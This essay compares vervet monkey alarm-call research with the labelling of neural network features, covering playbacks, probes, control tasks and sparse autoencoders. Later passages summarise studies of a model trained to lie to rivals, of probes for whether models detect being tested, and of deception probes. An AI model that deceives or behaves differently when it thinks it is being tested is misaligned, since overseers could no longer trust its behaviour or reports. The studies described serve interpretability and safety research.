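# Functional reference in animal calls and the meaning of neural network features

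## Alarm calls, network features and the question they share

Vervet monkeys, a small African species, give different alarm calls for different predators. Since 1980 their calls have been the standard example of *functional reference*, a term from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. A call has functional reference when it is specific to one kind of cause, such as a leopard, and the sound alone prompts responses suited to that cause. A call can meet this definition regardless of what, if anything, the monkeys have in mind.

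A similar question has come up about artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and many other AI systems. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, often find a pattern of internal activity that occurs with some topic or behaviour and name the pattern after it. The name suggests that the pattern stands for the topic. Ethologists named alarm calls in much the same way, then spent more than forty years debating whether the names were right and designing experiments to find out.

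### The Amboseli playbacks

Struhsaker (1967), in *Auditory communication among vervet monkeys (Cercopithecus aethiops)*, reported that the vervets of Amboseli, Kenya, gave different calls in response to snakes, birds of prey, and leopards and other hunting mammals. Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Bioacoustic Field Research*, wrote that Struhsaker's fieldwork produced 64 hours of taped calls, in which he distinguished at least 36 sounds and matched them to at least 18 different responses.

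Observation alone left a gap, though. A monkey that runs up a tree just after a leopard alarm may be reacting to the alarm. It may also have seen the leopard, or seen its neighbours run. Peter Marler, an ethologist at Rockefeller University in New York, sent two postdoctoral researchers, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, to Amboseli to separate these possibilities with playback experiments, in which researchers broadcast a recorded call when its usual cause is absent. (The idea was not new. Richard Garner had played phonograph recordings to zoo monkeys in 1890, but his work had dropped out of sight.)

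For *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980), Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler studied three wild groups of monkeys for 14 months. The groups averaged four adult males, seven or eight adult females and about a dozen young. The three alarms were easy to tell apart by ear. Leopard alarms were short tonal calls in a series, eagle alarms were low staccato grunts, and snake alarms were high-pitched "chutters". In each of 88 trials, the researchers hid a loudspeaker near at least five monkeys, filmed them for ten seconds, played one alarm and filmed for another ten seconds.

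A long or loud call might simply frighten monkeys more than a short or quiet one, so the team made long versions of each alarm (3.7 seconds on average) and short ones (0.3 seconds). They ran one series of trials at natural loudness and another in which the three alarms were about equally loud. They never played a recording to the same group twice within 24 hours, and they waited 15 minutes after any real alarm nearby.

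A trial counted as showing a response if at least one monkey did the thing in question for longer after the call than before it. With the monkeys on the ground, the counts were these:

| Call played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard alarm | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle alarm | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake alarm | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

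The trials show the textbook pattern, in which leopard alarms send monkeys up trees, eagle alarms make them look up or dive into bushes, and snake alarms make them look down. Each response suits the way the predator hunts. But the expected response was often missing, even though one monkey out of five or more was enough to count. In 11 of the 19 leopard trials no monkey ran into a tree, and in half of the eagle trials none looked up. When the monkeys were already in trees, the results were less clear-cut. At least one monkey looked up in 11 of 17 eagle trials, and at least one looked down in 12. Responses to snake alarms were more consistent, with monkeys looking down in all nine trials, although in five of them at least one monkey also looked up.

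The figures show that the type of call affected which responses were more likely. Several of the contrasts are statistically solid. For example, snake alarms made monkeys on the ground look down far more often than either of the other calls did. But the difference between leopard and eagle alarms in how often they sent monkeys up trees fell short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. The figures do not support the popular version, in which each call dependably sets off its own escape plan. Price and Fischer (2013) made the same point in *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, noting the "relatively high number" of vervets that did not respond appropriately. Poor sound quality may be part of the reason. Julia Fischer's retrospective, *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (2020), reports that the primate researcher Marc Hauser told her the calls sounded like a monkey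 in a tin can.

A later experiment with South African vervets found a weaker response. In *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, Ducheminsky (2013) played alarms for flying and ground predators and recorded how 154 individual monkeys reacted. In the ten seconds after the call, 22 took evasive action that suited the predator, 18 took evasive action that did not, and 114 took none. The most common reaction was to look towards the loudspeaker. Ducheminsky thought the response might have been weak because the groups were almost twice the size of those at Amboseli and more spread out, and monkeys farther from the sound were less likely to flee.

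Some of the gap between the two studies comes from how they counted responses. The rate of suitable responses, 22 in 154, is one in seven. If each of five monkeys independently had a one-in-seven chance of responding suitably, at least one would do so in about 54% of trials, close to what the Amboseli team found for leopard and eagle alarms. Monkeys in a group watch each other, though, so their responses aren't really independent. The 18 unsuitable escapes are harder to explain this way.

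The 1980 paper also covered what the monkeys called at, a part readers have tended to overlook. Adults gave leopard alarms mainly to leopards, eagle alarms mainly to martial eagles and snake alarms to pythons. Those three species and baboons, which had their own call, accounted for 64% of 122 well-documented adult alarms, and the rest went to something else. Infants were less selective and gave alarms to warthogs, pigeons and falling leaves. But they still gave leopard alarms mostly to mammals on the ground, eagle alarms to birds, and snake alarms to snakes and other long thin things.

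### Why "functional" reference

Darwin held in 1872 that animal signals are read-outs of the animal's inner state (Scarantino and Clay 2014, *Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential*). Some writers in the 1970s took the same view of vervet alarm calls, holding that they expressed different levels of arousal and did not refer to a definite outside object. On that account, a listener learns how aroused the caller is but has to find out the cause some other way.

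In the playbacks, only the type of call accounted for the differences in the monkeys' responses. The caller's age and sex did not, and neither did the call's length and loudness, which tend to rise with excitement. This is evidence against the view that the calls convey only arousal. Seyfarth and colleagues concluded that the monkeys behaved as though each alarm "designated different external objects or events", and they described the alarms as rudimentary semantic signals.

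The experiment supported only part of that strong conclusion. The results count against a single scale of alarm that runs from mild to severe, but each call could still express a separate kind of fear for each predator. The results also cannot show whether a call means "leopard" or "get up a tree", because a playback shows only what listeners do, and a listener might respond the same way to either meaning. The experiment provided no evidence about the callers. A person who shouts "leopard!" usually wants someone else to know about the leopard. Price and Fischer describe a general consensus that animal callers have no such motive and that their calling does not depend on working out what their listeners know or believe.

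So Marler, with Christopher Evans and Marc Hauser, adopted the more cautious term "functional reference" in 1992, and Joseph Macedonia and Evans set out tests for it in 1993. As Fischer explains it, the word "functional" stressed that the alarm system works similarly to referential communication, though the mechanisms are very different, at least in the caller. Researchers soon applied the term to chickens as well as vervets. In *On the meaning of alarm calls*, Evans, Evans and Marler (1993) found that hens crouched and were more likely to look up when they heard the alarm for flying predators, but stood tall and watchful when they heard the alarm for ground predators. They classed both alarms as functionally referential because the sound carried enough information about its cause for other hens to respond appropriately without cues from the caller's behaviour.

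The definition has two parts. Scarantino and Clay state it for a kind of signal, X, and a kind of event or situation, Y. Xs functionally refer to Ys if they meet both of these criteria:

- Production criterion: Ys reliably produce Xs, and nothing else does, or very little else.
- Perception criterion: when Ys and other contextual cues are absent, Xs still reliably elicit responses in receivers that are adaptive to Ys.

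The production criterion requires that leopards reliably elicit the call and that the call be rare when there is no leopard. A call that monkeys give to every leopard and also to every falling branch fails. As Macedonia and Evans allowed, the class of causes may be broad (birds of prey) or narrow (one species of eagle), as long as monkeys rarely give the call to anything outside that class. Playbacks test the perception criterion, under which context cues may well help receivers in the wild but must not be essential. Context cues are anything besides the signal that helps a receiver work out the signal's cause or choose a response.

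Neither criterion specifies how reliable is reliable enough, so under a strict reading the vervets could fail either one. They responded as expected in only 8 of 19 leopard trials, and only 64% of adult alarms were given to the four main species. A later acoustic reanalysis also found that some of the alarms shade into calls that vervets give in fights. Fischer and Brandon Wheeler proposed in 2012 to drop the term "functional reference". Still, the definition replaced a vague question about meaning with two things that researchers can measure without taking a view about minds. It can therefore be applied to systems even when people dispute whether they have minds.

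### What researchers find inside a network

A language model is a network that produces text. It takes in writing as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes up through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones below. These numbers are the network's *activations*, and they change with every input. Training fixes a separate set of numbers, the weights, which determine how each layer computes its activations. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number.

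Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s examined neurons in text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and the length of a line. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look at *directions*, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons. A direction can be strongly present in the activations even when no single neuron in it stands out.

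One way to find a direction is to start from a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the tense from the activations alone. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, information about tense is present at that layer, though the rest of the network may not use it.

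A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few ingredients. If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, the SAE approximates it as

$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each $f_i$ is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the SAE both for errors in the sum and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any token. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. For example, a layer with 4,000 neurons might get 100,000 directions. This is based on the hypothesis that networks represent more things than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues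 note that by mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs on networks with billions of weights.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions, SAE dictionary elements and the parts of larger circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists all four and notes that they are all units inside the model on which a researcher can intervene.

There are two basic interventions. In *steering*, the researcher adds a feature to the activations, or strengthens it, by changing $x$ to $x + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the later layers run as usual. This tests whether the feature is enough to shift the output. In *ablation*, the researcher removes the feature by changing $x$ to $x - f_i d_i$ and looks for what the network then fails to do. This tests whether the feature is necessary, although a null result is hard to interpret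 because another feature may have the same effect.

An SAE produces numbered directions without descriptions, so somebody has to decide what each feature is about. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the typical approach, which is to look at the data on which the feature is most active. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation at every token, and pulls out the passages with the highest values. A person or a second language model then reads these passages and writes a short description that fits them, called the feature's *label*. Using a language model is the only practical way to label thousands of features. If the top twenty passages are all news reports about earthquakes, the label will probably be "earthquakes".

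A careful researcher then tests the label. A person or model given only the label predicts how active the feature will be on new passages, and the researcher compares the predictions with the real values. Without such a test, there is little evidence for the label. Someone who reads only the top twenty passages won't find out if the feature is also faintly active on thousands of passages about insurance, or inactive on some earthquake reports. The top passages provide evidence for one part of the production criterion, that the topic tends to be present when the feature is strongly active.

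### Caller, call and receiver

The phrase "the earthquake feature" is ambiguous because "feature" can mean a property of the input or a part of the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses the first sense, defining a feature as a property of the input that the activations encode. Given the word "dog", for instance, a model may pick up the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the second sense, defining features as the fundamental units of a network's representations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already mixed the two. It starts from the properties of the input that neurons respond to, acknowledges that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and finally considers defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably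 dedicate a neuron.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend philosophers' long-used distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The *vehicle* is the internal signal or pattern of activity that does the representing, and the *content* is the outside condition it represents. Asking what contents a model represents is then a separate research question from asking which vehicles it uses, such as single neurons or directions.

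An alarm call (the vehicle) is easy to tell apart from what it is about (the content), such as a leopard. Ethologists have two sets of names for the calls. "Chirp", "rraup" and "chutter" describe the sounds, while "leopard alarm", "eagle alarm" and "snake alarm" imply a theory of what the sounds are about. Similarly, a network feature has a serial number, which is neutral, and a label, which implies a theory of what the feature is about. It is safest to use the word "feature" only for the vehicle and to leave all claims about content to the label.

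At a first pass, Williams and colleagues write, a feature involves a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition, one that the model exploits in carrying out a task. That has the same two halves as functional reference. The correspondence is a matter for the production criterion, and the exploiting is a matter for the perception criterion, provided that something in the network can play the listener. The later layers can:

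| Role | Alarm calls | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The monkey that gives the alarm | The earlier layers, which compute the feature's activation from the text |
| Signal | The sound | The activation of the feature |
| Receiver | The monkeys in earshot | The later layers, which compute the output |
| Referent (what the signal supposedly stands for) | The leopard | The topic in the label |
| Context cues | The sight of the predator, the behaviour of other monkeys | All the other activations that feed into the later layers |
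| Playback | A recorded alarm with no leopard about | Steering on a text that has nothing to do with the topic |

On this scheme, labelling a feature from its top passages corresponds to Struhsaker's fieldwork, because in both cases someone notes what is present when the signal occurs. Steering corresponds to what Seyfarth and Cheney did next. If a researcher adds the "earthquakes" feature while the model is writing a soup recipe, the perception criterion requires output that suits earthquakes, such as mentions of tremors and aftershocks. Output that merely gets worse would not count, just as a monkey jumping at any loud noise would not show that a particular call refers to leopards.

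The correspondence is imperfect, because a caller and its listeners are separate animals with different interests, while training adjusts a network's earlier and later layers together towards a single objective. Anyone with a microphone can also pick out a call, whereas researchers have to decide which neuron or direction to treat as the signal.

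## Correlation, and why it does not pick out one content

Once a researcher has settled on a signal to study, naming it usually comes down to a short argument. Take a signal X, such as the snake alarm or an SAE feature, and a candidate referent Y:

1. X correlates with Y.
2. Anything that correlates with Y carries information about Y.
3. So X carries information about Y.
4. So X represents Y.

Fieldwork or a set of top passages can support line 1. Line 2 is close to a definition of "information", and line 3 follows. The step to line 4 is the problem. A signal that represents Y is about Y and not about something else, but every signal correlates with many things, and the argument works equally well for all of them. For example, a feature whose top passages are news reports about earthquakes correlates with earthquakes, but also with disasters, place names, casualty figures and the house style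 of news agencies.

### Two senses of "means"

Scarantino and Clay have a name for each side of this gap. X has *meaning as correlation* with respect to Y when

$p(Y \mid X) \neq p(Y)$

A signal carries information about Y when the chance of Y given the signal differs from the chance of Y overall. The chance can be higher or lower, so a call that monkeys gave only when no leopard was near would also carry information about leopards. A correlation makes it possible for listeners to learn something, so a call can carry information even if nobody hears it or learns from it.

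In *meaning as reference*, X refers to Y when X's effect on a receiver indicates that the receiver takes X to stand for Y. Even complete records of when vervets call can't establish that. Scarantino and Clay point out that snake alarms correlate with snakes, the caller's fear and other vervets' escape movements, and that the correlation with fear is probably stronger than the one with snakes. If a call meant whatever it correlated with most strongly, the snake alarm would mean that the caller is afraid.

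The distinction matters in a dispute about baboons. In 1997 Palombit, Seyfarth and Cheney played the screams of female baboons to males, sometimes together with the threat calls of a male who might kill the female's infant. Males with an established bond to the female were more likely than others to approach. Wheeler and Fischer, who wanted to discuss the meaning that listeners attribute to signals instead of reference, held that both groups inferred a likely infanticide and only the bonded males chose to act. Scarantino and Clay reply that the data don't support this. The scream correlates with the female's fear as well as with infanticide, and the males who stayed put didn't show which of the two they had inferred, if either. Scarantino and Clay would suspend judgement about those males. They accept that this strict policy will miss some cases, since it gives no credit to a listener who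 understands a signal and ignores it.

Wheeler and Fischer described their notion of meaning as essentially the philosopher Paul Grice's "natural meaning". In *Meaning* (1957), Grice gave the example of spots that mean measles. Natural meaning guarantees truth, so if the spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Words carry no such guarantee, because "there is a fire" means the same thing even when there is no fire.

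Alarm calls fit Grice's natural meaning badly, because a signal can naturally mean that a snake is present only if one is. A recorded alarm played when there is no snake cannot have that meaning, and neither can an alarm that a vervet gives to a stick, so natural meaning leaves no room for false alarms. Wheeler and Fischer in fact relied on a weaker notion, that a signal indicates how likely something is because the two tend to occur together. This allows for false alarms, but it still treats meaning as correlation, and a call correlates with more than one thing that could be its content.

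### Snakes or fear: a worked example

Choosing the strongest correlate doesn't settle what a call means, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone watches one vervet for 1,000 short periods. A snake is present in 20 of them, and the vervet is afraid in 60, including all 20 snake periods. It calls in 18 of the snake periods and 12 of the other 40 fearful ones, for a total of 30 calls, and never calls when it is calm.

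Of those 30 calls, 18 come with a snake and all 30 come with fear. So p(snake given call) is 0.60 and p(fear given call) is 1.0, which favours fear. But fear was three times as common to begin with. The call raises the probability of a snake from 0.02 to 0.60, a 30-fold increase, and the probability of fear from 0.06 to 1.0, about 17-fold. That favours the snake. Other reasonable measures are split as well:

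| Measure | Snake | Fear | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Y given a call | 0.60 | 1.00 | Fear |
| Factor by which a call multiplies the probability of Y | 30 | 17 | Snake |
| Amount a call adds to the probability of Y | 0.58 | 0.94 | Fear |
| Probability of a call given Y | 0.90 | 0.50 | Snake |
| Information about Y, in bits | 0.09 | 0.13 | Fear |
| Share of the initial uncertainty about Y removed | 65% | 41% | Snake |

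(The last two rows use mutual information, which is the average drop in uncertainty about Y from knowing whether the vervet called.)

These measures are all correct, but they are suited to different questions. Fear is the best single guess about what is true when the alarm sounds, while the snake is the one of the two that rarely occurs without a call. The statistics don't determine which of these questions is about meaning.

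The columns differ only because the vervet is also afraid in 40 periods when there is no snake. If only snakes frightened this vervet, it would be afraid in exactly the periods when a snake was present. The columns would then match in every row, and further observation could not tell fear and snakes apart. That would take an experiment that produced one without the other.

### What a probe shows

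With a probe, the researcher picks Y first and then searches the activations for whatever predicts it best. A linear probe computes

$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy: as Barez and colleagues note, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

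A calculation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. Suppose a network stores two independent on-off properties in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each property is on with probability $p$. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of either property, however rare they are. A readout that treats positive values of $h$ as $f_1$ and negative values as $f_2$ is wrong only when both are on, and it explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is 99% when $p = 0.01$. A researcher who used only a linear probe might conclude that the network barely tracked either property.

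Probes that are too flexible cause the opposite problem, because they can learn a task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on random tags only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

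A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. The two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the more flexible probe could have got most of its score by memorising. The control also changed which ELMo layer looked better at grammar. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26).

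*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines but objected to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random tag, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. Although a control task can expose a probe that has memorised its answers, it can't detect when a probe has found a real pattern in the activations and attached the wrong label to it.

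### Pulling a label apart from its correlates

More recent controls address the wrong-label problem. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw test questions during training, keeps the random-label control and also compares the probe with the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If the probe does no better than that classifier, its accuracy gives no reason to think it detects anything beyond those differences.

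Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied a case much like the snake and the fear. Researchers have trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary users' prompts, and have taken success as evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested. But test prompts usually have rigid formats such as multiple choice, while ordinary prompts are chatty, so purpose and format are correlated. Devbunova separated them by having a language model rewrite ordinary prompts as benchmark questions, and by adding conversational test prompts. A probe of the usual kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tracked format, classing 94.5% of the rewritten ordinary prompts as tests and none of the conversational test prompts.

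Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted purpose. The new probe classed only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts as tests, and it caught all the conversational tests. Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying concept, but the results don't establish this. All the ordinary prompts, and none of the tests, came from one collection of user chats, so the probe may have learned to detect the source instead. Devbunova's further check supports this explanation, because the probe classed all 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as ordinary use, even though they are clearly tests.

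Sometimes the training data cannot separate two labels at all. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and demonstrates it with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret digit, 0 or 1, which it must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true digit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies and different with rivals, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

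Jayabahu trained the model Gemma-2-9B, by reward, to lie to rivals every time. On rival trials, the probe from ally trials scored 0.006 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. It is tempting to say that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the digit was still there to be read. (Since the digit appears in the prompt, the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it.)

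Other probes have failed in similar ways. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers attribute human traits to AI models, found in stress tests that deception probes often responded to harmless sarcasm and recitation. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency tended to pick up the language and topic of the text. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess-playing networks in which probes scored 0.89 out of 1 at detecting whether a player could still castle, even when the network had random weights and so had learned no chess. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the layout of the game transcript, which are easy to detect.

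A label can also pass such tests. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They used a simple probe, the average activations for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones, and counted a result as a success only if it clearly beat the same probe with shuffled labels. They also reasoned that a direction for grammaticality should carry over to kinds of error it was not built from, but not to sentences that are merely implausible or false. It carried over to a broad range of errors and, to some degree, to other languages, and differences in plausibility or truth could not fully explain the separation. This is much better evidence for a label than accuracy on one dataset, though each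 control can rule out only a correlate that somebody thought of.

### Grading the claims

To find out whether the network depends on the information a probe reads, a researcher has to intervene. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of *amnesic probing*, in which researchers remove the information a probe would use and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The effect can be tiny. Shi and colleagues report that ablating a single neuron that detects French text raised a 70-million-parameter model's prediction error by 8%, but a similar ablation in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%.

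A property that accounts for more of the variance in a network's activations is not necessarily more important to what the network does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new inputs, but just before the output, the easy property accounted for over half the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. Interpreting the network by the property that accounted for the most variance would have missed the hard property, even though the network had learned both.

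Two works from 2026 sort claims about representation by what they commit a researcher to. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and find three levels. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about network features on a scale of six. The two schemes line up only in part:

| Question | Baker and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
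|---|---|---|
| Does the state carry any information about Y? | Level 1, information | L1, representation |
| Can a decoder of a stated kind read Y from it? | Level 2, usable | L2, accessibility |
| Does Y matter to the system's goals? | Level 2, usable | – |
| Has the researcher recovered the network's own direction for Y? | – | L3, identification |
| Does the network behave the same with a reconstruction in place of its activations? | – | L4, functional substitution |
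| Does changing the state change behaviour as the claim implies? | Level 3, used | L5, causal deployment |
| Does the account predict results that it was not fitted to? | – | L6, mechanistic faithfulness |

Researchers use the word "representation" differently. Shi and colleagues use it for the weakest claim on the scale, while Baker and colleagues treat each level as a legitimate notion of representation that suits a different kind of research. A successful probe supports L1 or L2 on the six-step scale, and Level 1 or 2 on the other.

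In either scheme, meeting a higher condition does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. For example, a network might use a property in a form that no simple decoder can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data while it stays encrypted.

Reaching the top of the three-level scheme doesn't settle a state's content either. Baker and colleagues point out that scientists have known for decades that activity in a frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, drives the frog to snap at prey. They still disagree about whether that activity represents frog food or small moving objects. It takes more work to show that a state's effects suit one candidate content better than another than to show that it has effects. Scarantino and Clay make that further step central to their revised definition of functional reference.

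### The case for calling any informative state a representation

On the most permissive usage, Level 1, any state that carries information about Y represents Y. Every layer of a network then represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This usage is fairly common in machine learning, and Baker and colleagues give several reasons for it. It requires only a measurable statistical dependence, so researchers can test it without first agreeing on a theory of content. It also lets them ask useful mathematical questions, such as whether a layer keeps everything a task needs and discards the rest, without arguing over whether the layer "really" represents anything. Stricter usages, by contrast, exclude information that a network carries but never uses, even though engineers may need that information when they retrain the network for a new task.

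The permissive usage also has problems, which the same paper sets out. Under this usage, causes and effects represent each other. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and at Level 1 such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. There is also no principled way to say that a state misrepresents anything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a related objection, the philosopher William Ramsey's "job description challenge". Calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not, and at Level 1 it is hard to see what that would be.

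Researchers seem to use Level 1 partly out of caution. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used in print. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but its results fit the idea that researchers keep to the weaker claim because it is the one their data can support.

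The permissive usage does little harm as long as everyone remembers how weak it is, but a label makes this easy to forget because it names only one thing. At Level 1, "this feature represents earthquakes" and "this feature represents the house style of news agencies" may well both be true, and a researcher who accepts the usage has no grounds for preferring one to the other.

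## What counts as one signal: call types and features

Every measure in the snake-and-fear example depended on the observer's decision, before counting, to treat the vervet's 30 calls as the same signal. A snake was present for 18 of them. Suppose a second observer notices in the recordings that the 12 calls without a snake are slightly harsher, and classifies them as a separate type. The other 18 calls now go with a snake every time, so the probability of a snake given the call rises from 0.60 to 1.00, though the vervet's behavior hasn't changed. Anyone who wants to know what a signal means therefore needs an independent reason to treat it as one signal.

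### Discrete and graded calls

A repertoire is *discrete* if its calls fall into separate groups with few intermediates, and *graded* if intermediates are common. Barbary macaques, monkeys from Morocco and Algeria, give shrill barks at disturbances such as dogs and people. These barks vary along a continuum and are a standard example of grading.

Campbell's monkeys looked like the opposite case. In 2009 Karim Ouattara, Alban Lemasson and Klaus Zuberbühler described six loud calls of males in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast: boom, krak, hok, krak-oo, hok-oo and wak-oo. Males gave kraks mainly to leopards and hoks mainly to crowned eagles, and the "-oo" seemed to work like a suffix. In 2013 Sumir Keenan, Lemasson and Zuberbühler measured the alarm calls in detail and found some grading between calls with different names. "Krak" may still be a useful name, but when a call falls near the border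 between two types, the person transcribing it partly decides which name it gets.

Researchers can test a proposed call type in two ways. The first uses only the sound. They measure each recording's length, pitch, noisiness and so on, which turns every call into a point in a space of measurements. A clustering program then groups the points with no information about when the monkeys called. If the types are real, the points should form clumps with gaps between them. But many clustering programs return as many groups as the researchers ask for, even if there are no gaps. So the researchers also have to check that the groups are better separated than groups cut from a continuum would be, and that the groups still appear when they use different measurements.

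The other test is whether listeners treat the variants differently. The researcher plays examples of one variant until the listener stops reacting, then plays another. If the reaction comes back, the listener can tell the two apart. Julia Fischer used this method with Barbary macaques and reported in 1998 that they sort their shrill barks into two types, even though the barks are graded. People do something similar with speech, hearing either "b" or "p" when a synthesiser moves smoothly from one to the other. The two tests can also differ in the opposite way, since a program may find acoustic groups that make no difference to how listeners respond.

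### How a sparse autoencoder draws the lines

A bark has the same shape whoever records it. An SAE feature, by contrast, depends partly on how the researcher set up the SAE. In the standard version, training looks for the dictionary that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term is the error in $\hat{x}$, the SAE's approximation to the activations $x$. The second term is the total strength of the active features, weighted by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest features. Neither term measures meaning or what the later layers do with a direction.

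The second term can favour the wrong units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network has separate directions for three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with nine can have a feature for every combination, including "blue square". If the blue and square directions are at right angles, each with strength 1, and every dictionary direction has length 1, both SAEs reconstruct the blue square perfectly. But the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the six-feature SAE and only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, for the nine-feature SAE. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

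In *feature splitting*, one broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which has more room for them. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. In a larger dictionary for the same network, it split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

*Feature absorption* is harder to spot, because the broad feature remains but is inactive on some words it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S, and a larger version adds one for the word "short". Both could be active on "short", but the penalty is lower if the "short" direction also includes the component for an initial S and the general feature stays at zero. A researcher who reads the general feature's top passages will see many S words and no sign of the gap. Someone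 testing the production criterion would then find that the feature is inactive on a word that begins with S, and might attribute the SAE's error to the network.

The number of features allowed to be active at once also matters. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SAEs trained on the small language model GPT-2 to measure how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare features, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, that chance fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as the number of features allowed per token rose from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who tuned the SAE for accuracy would have made its rare features less dependable. Quadrupling the size of the dictionary made almost no difference to how often rare features stayed active. Huang and colleagues point out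 that some rare features may track exact wording, and those ought to turn off when the text is paraphrased. But this can't explain why the same network's features became less stable when only the number allowed per token changed.

### Is there a right dictionary?

Leask and colleagues tested whether a big enough dictionary removes these problems. They asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further.

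To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE one at a time to a smaller SAE for the same layer. If a feature duplicates something the smaller SAE already has, the reconstruction should get worse, because the same information is counted twice. If the feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing something. Many features improved the reconstruction. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature SAE had nothing close to it. Altogether, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller SAE.

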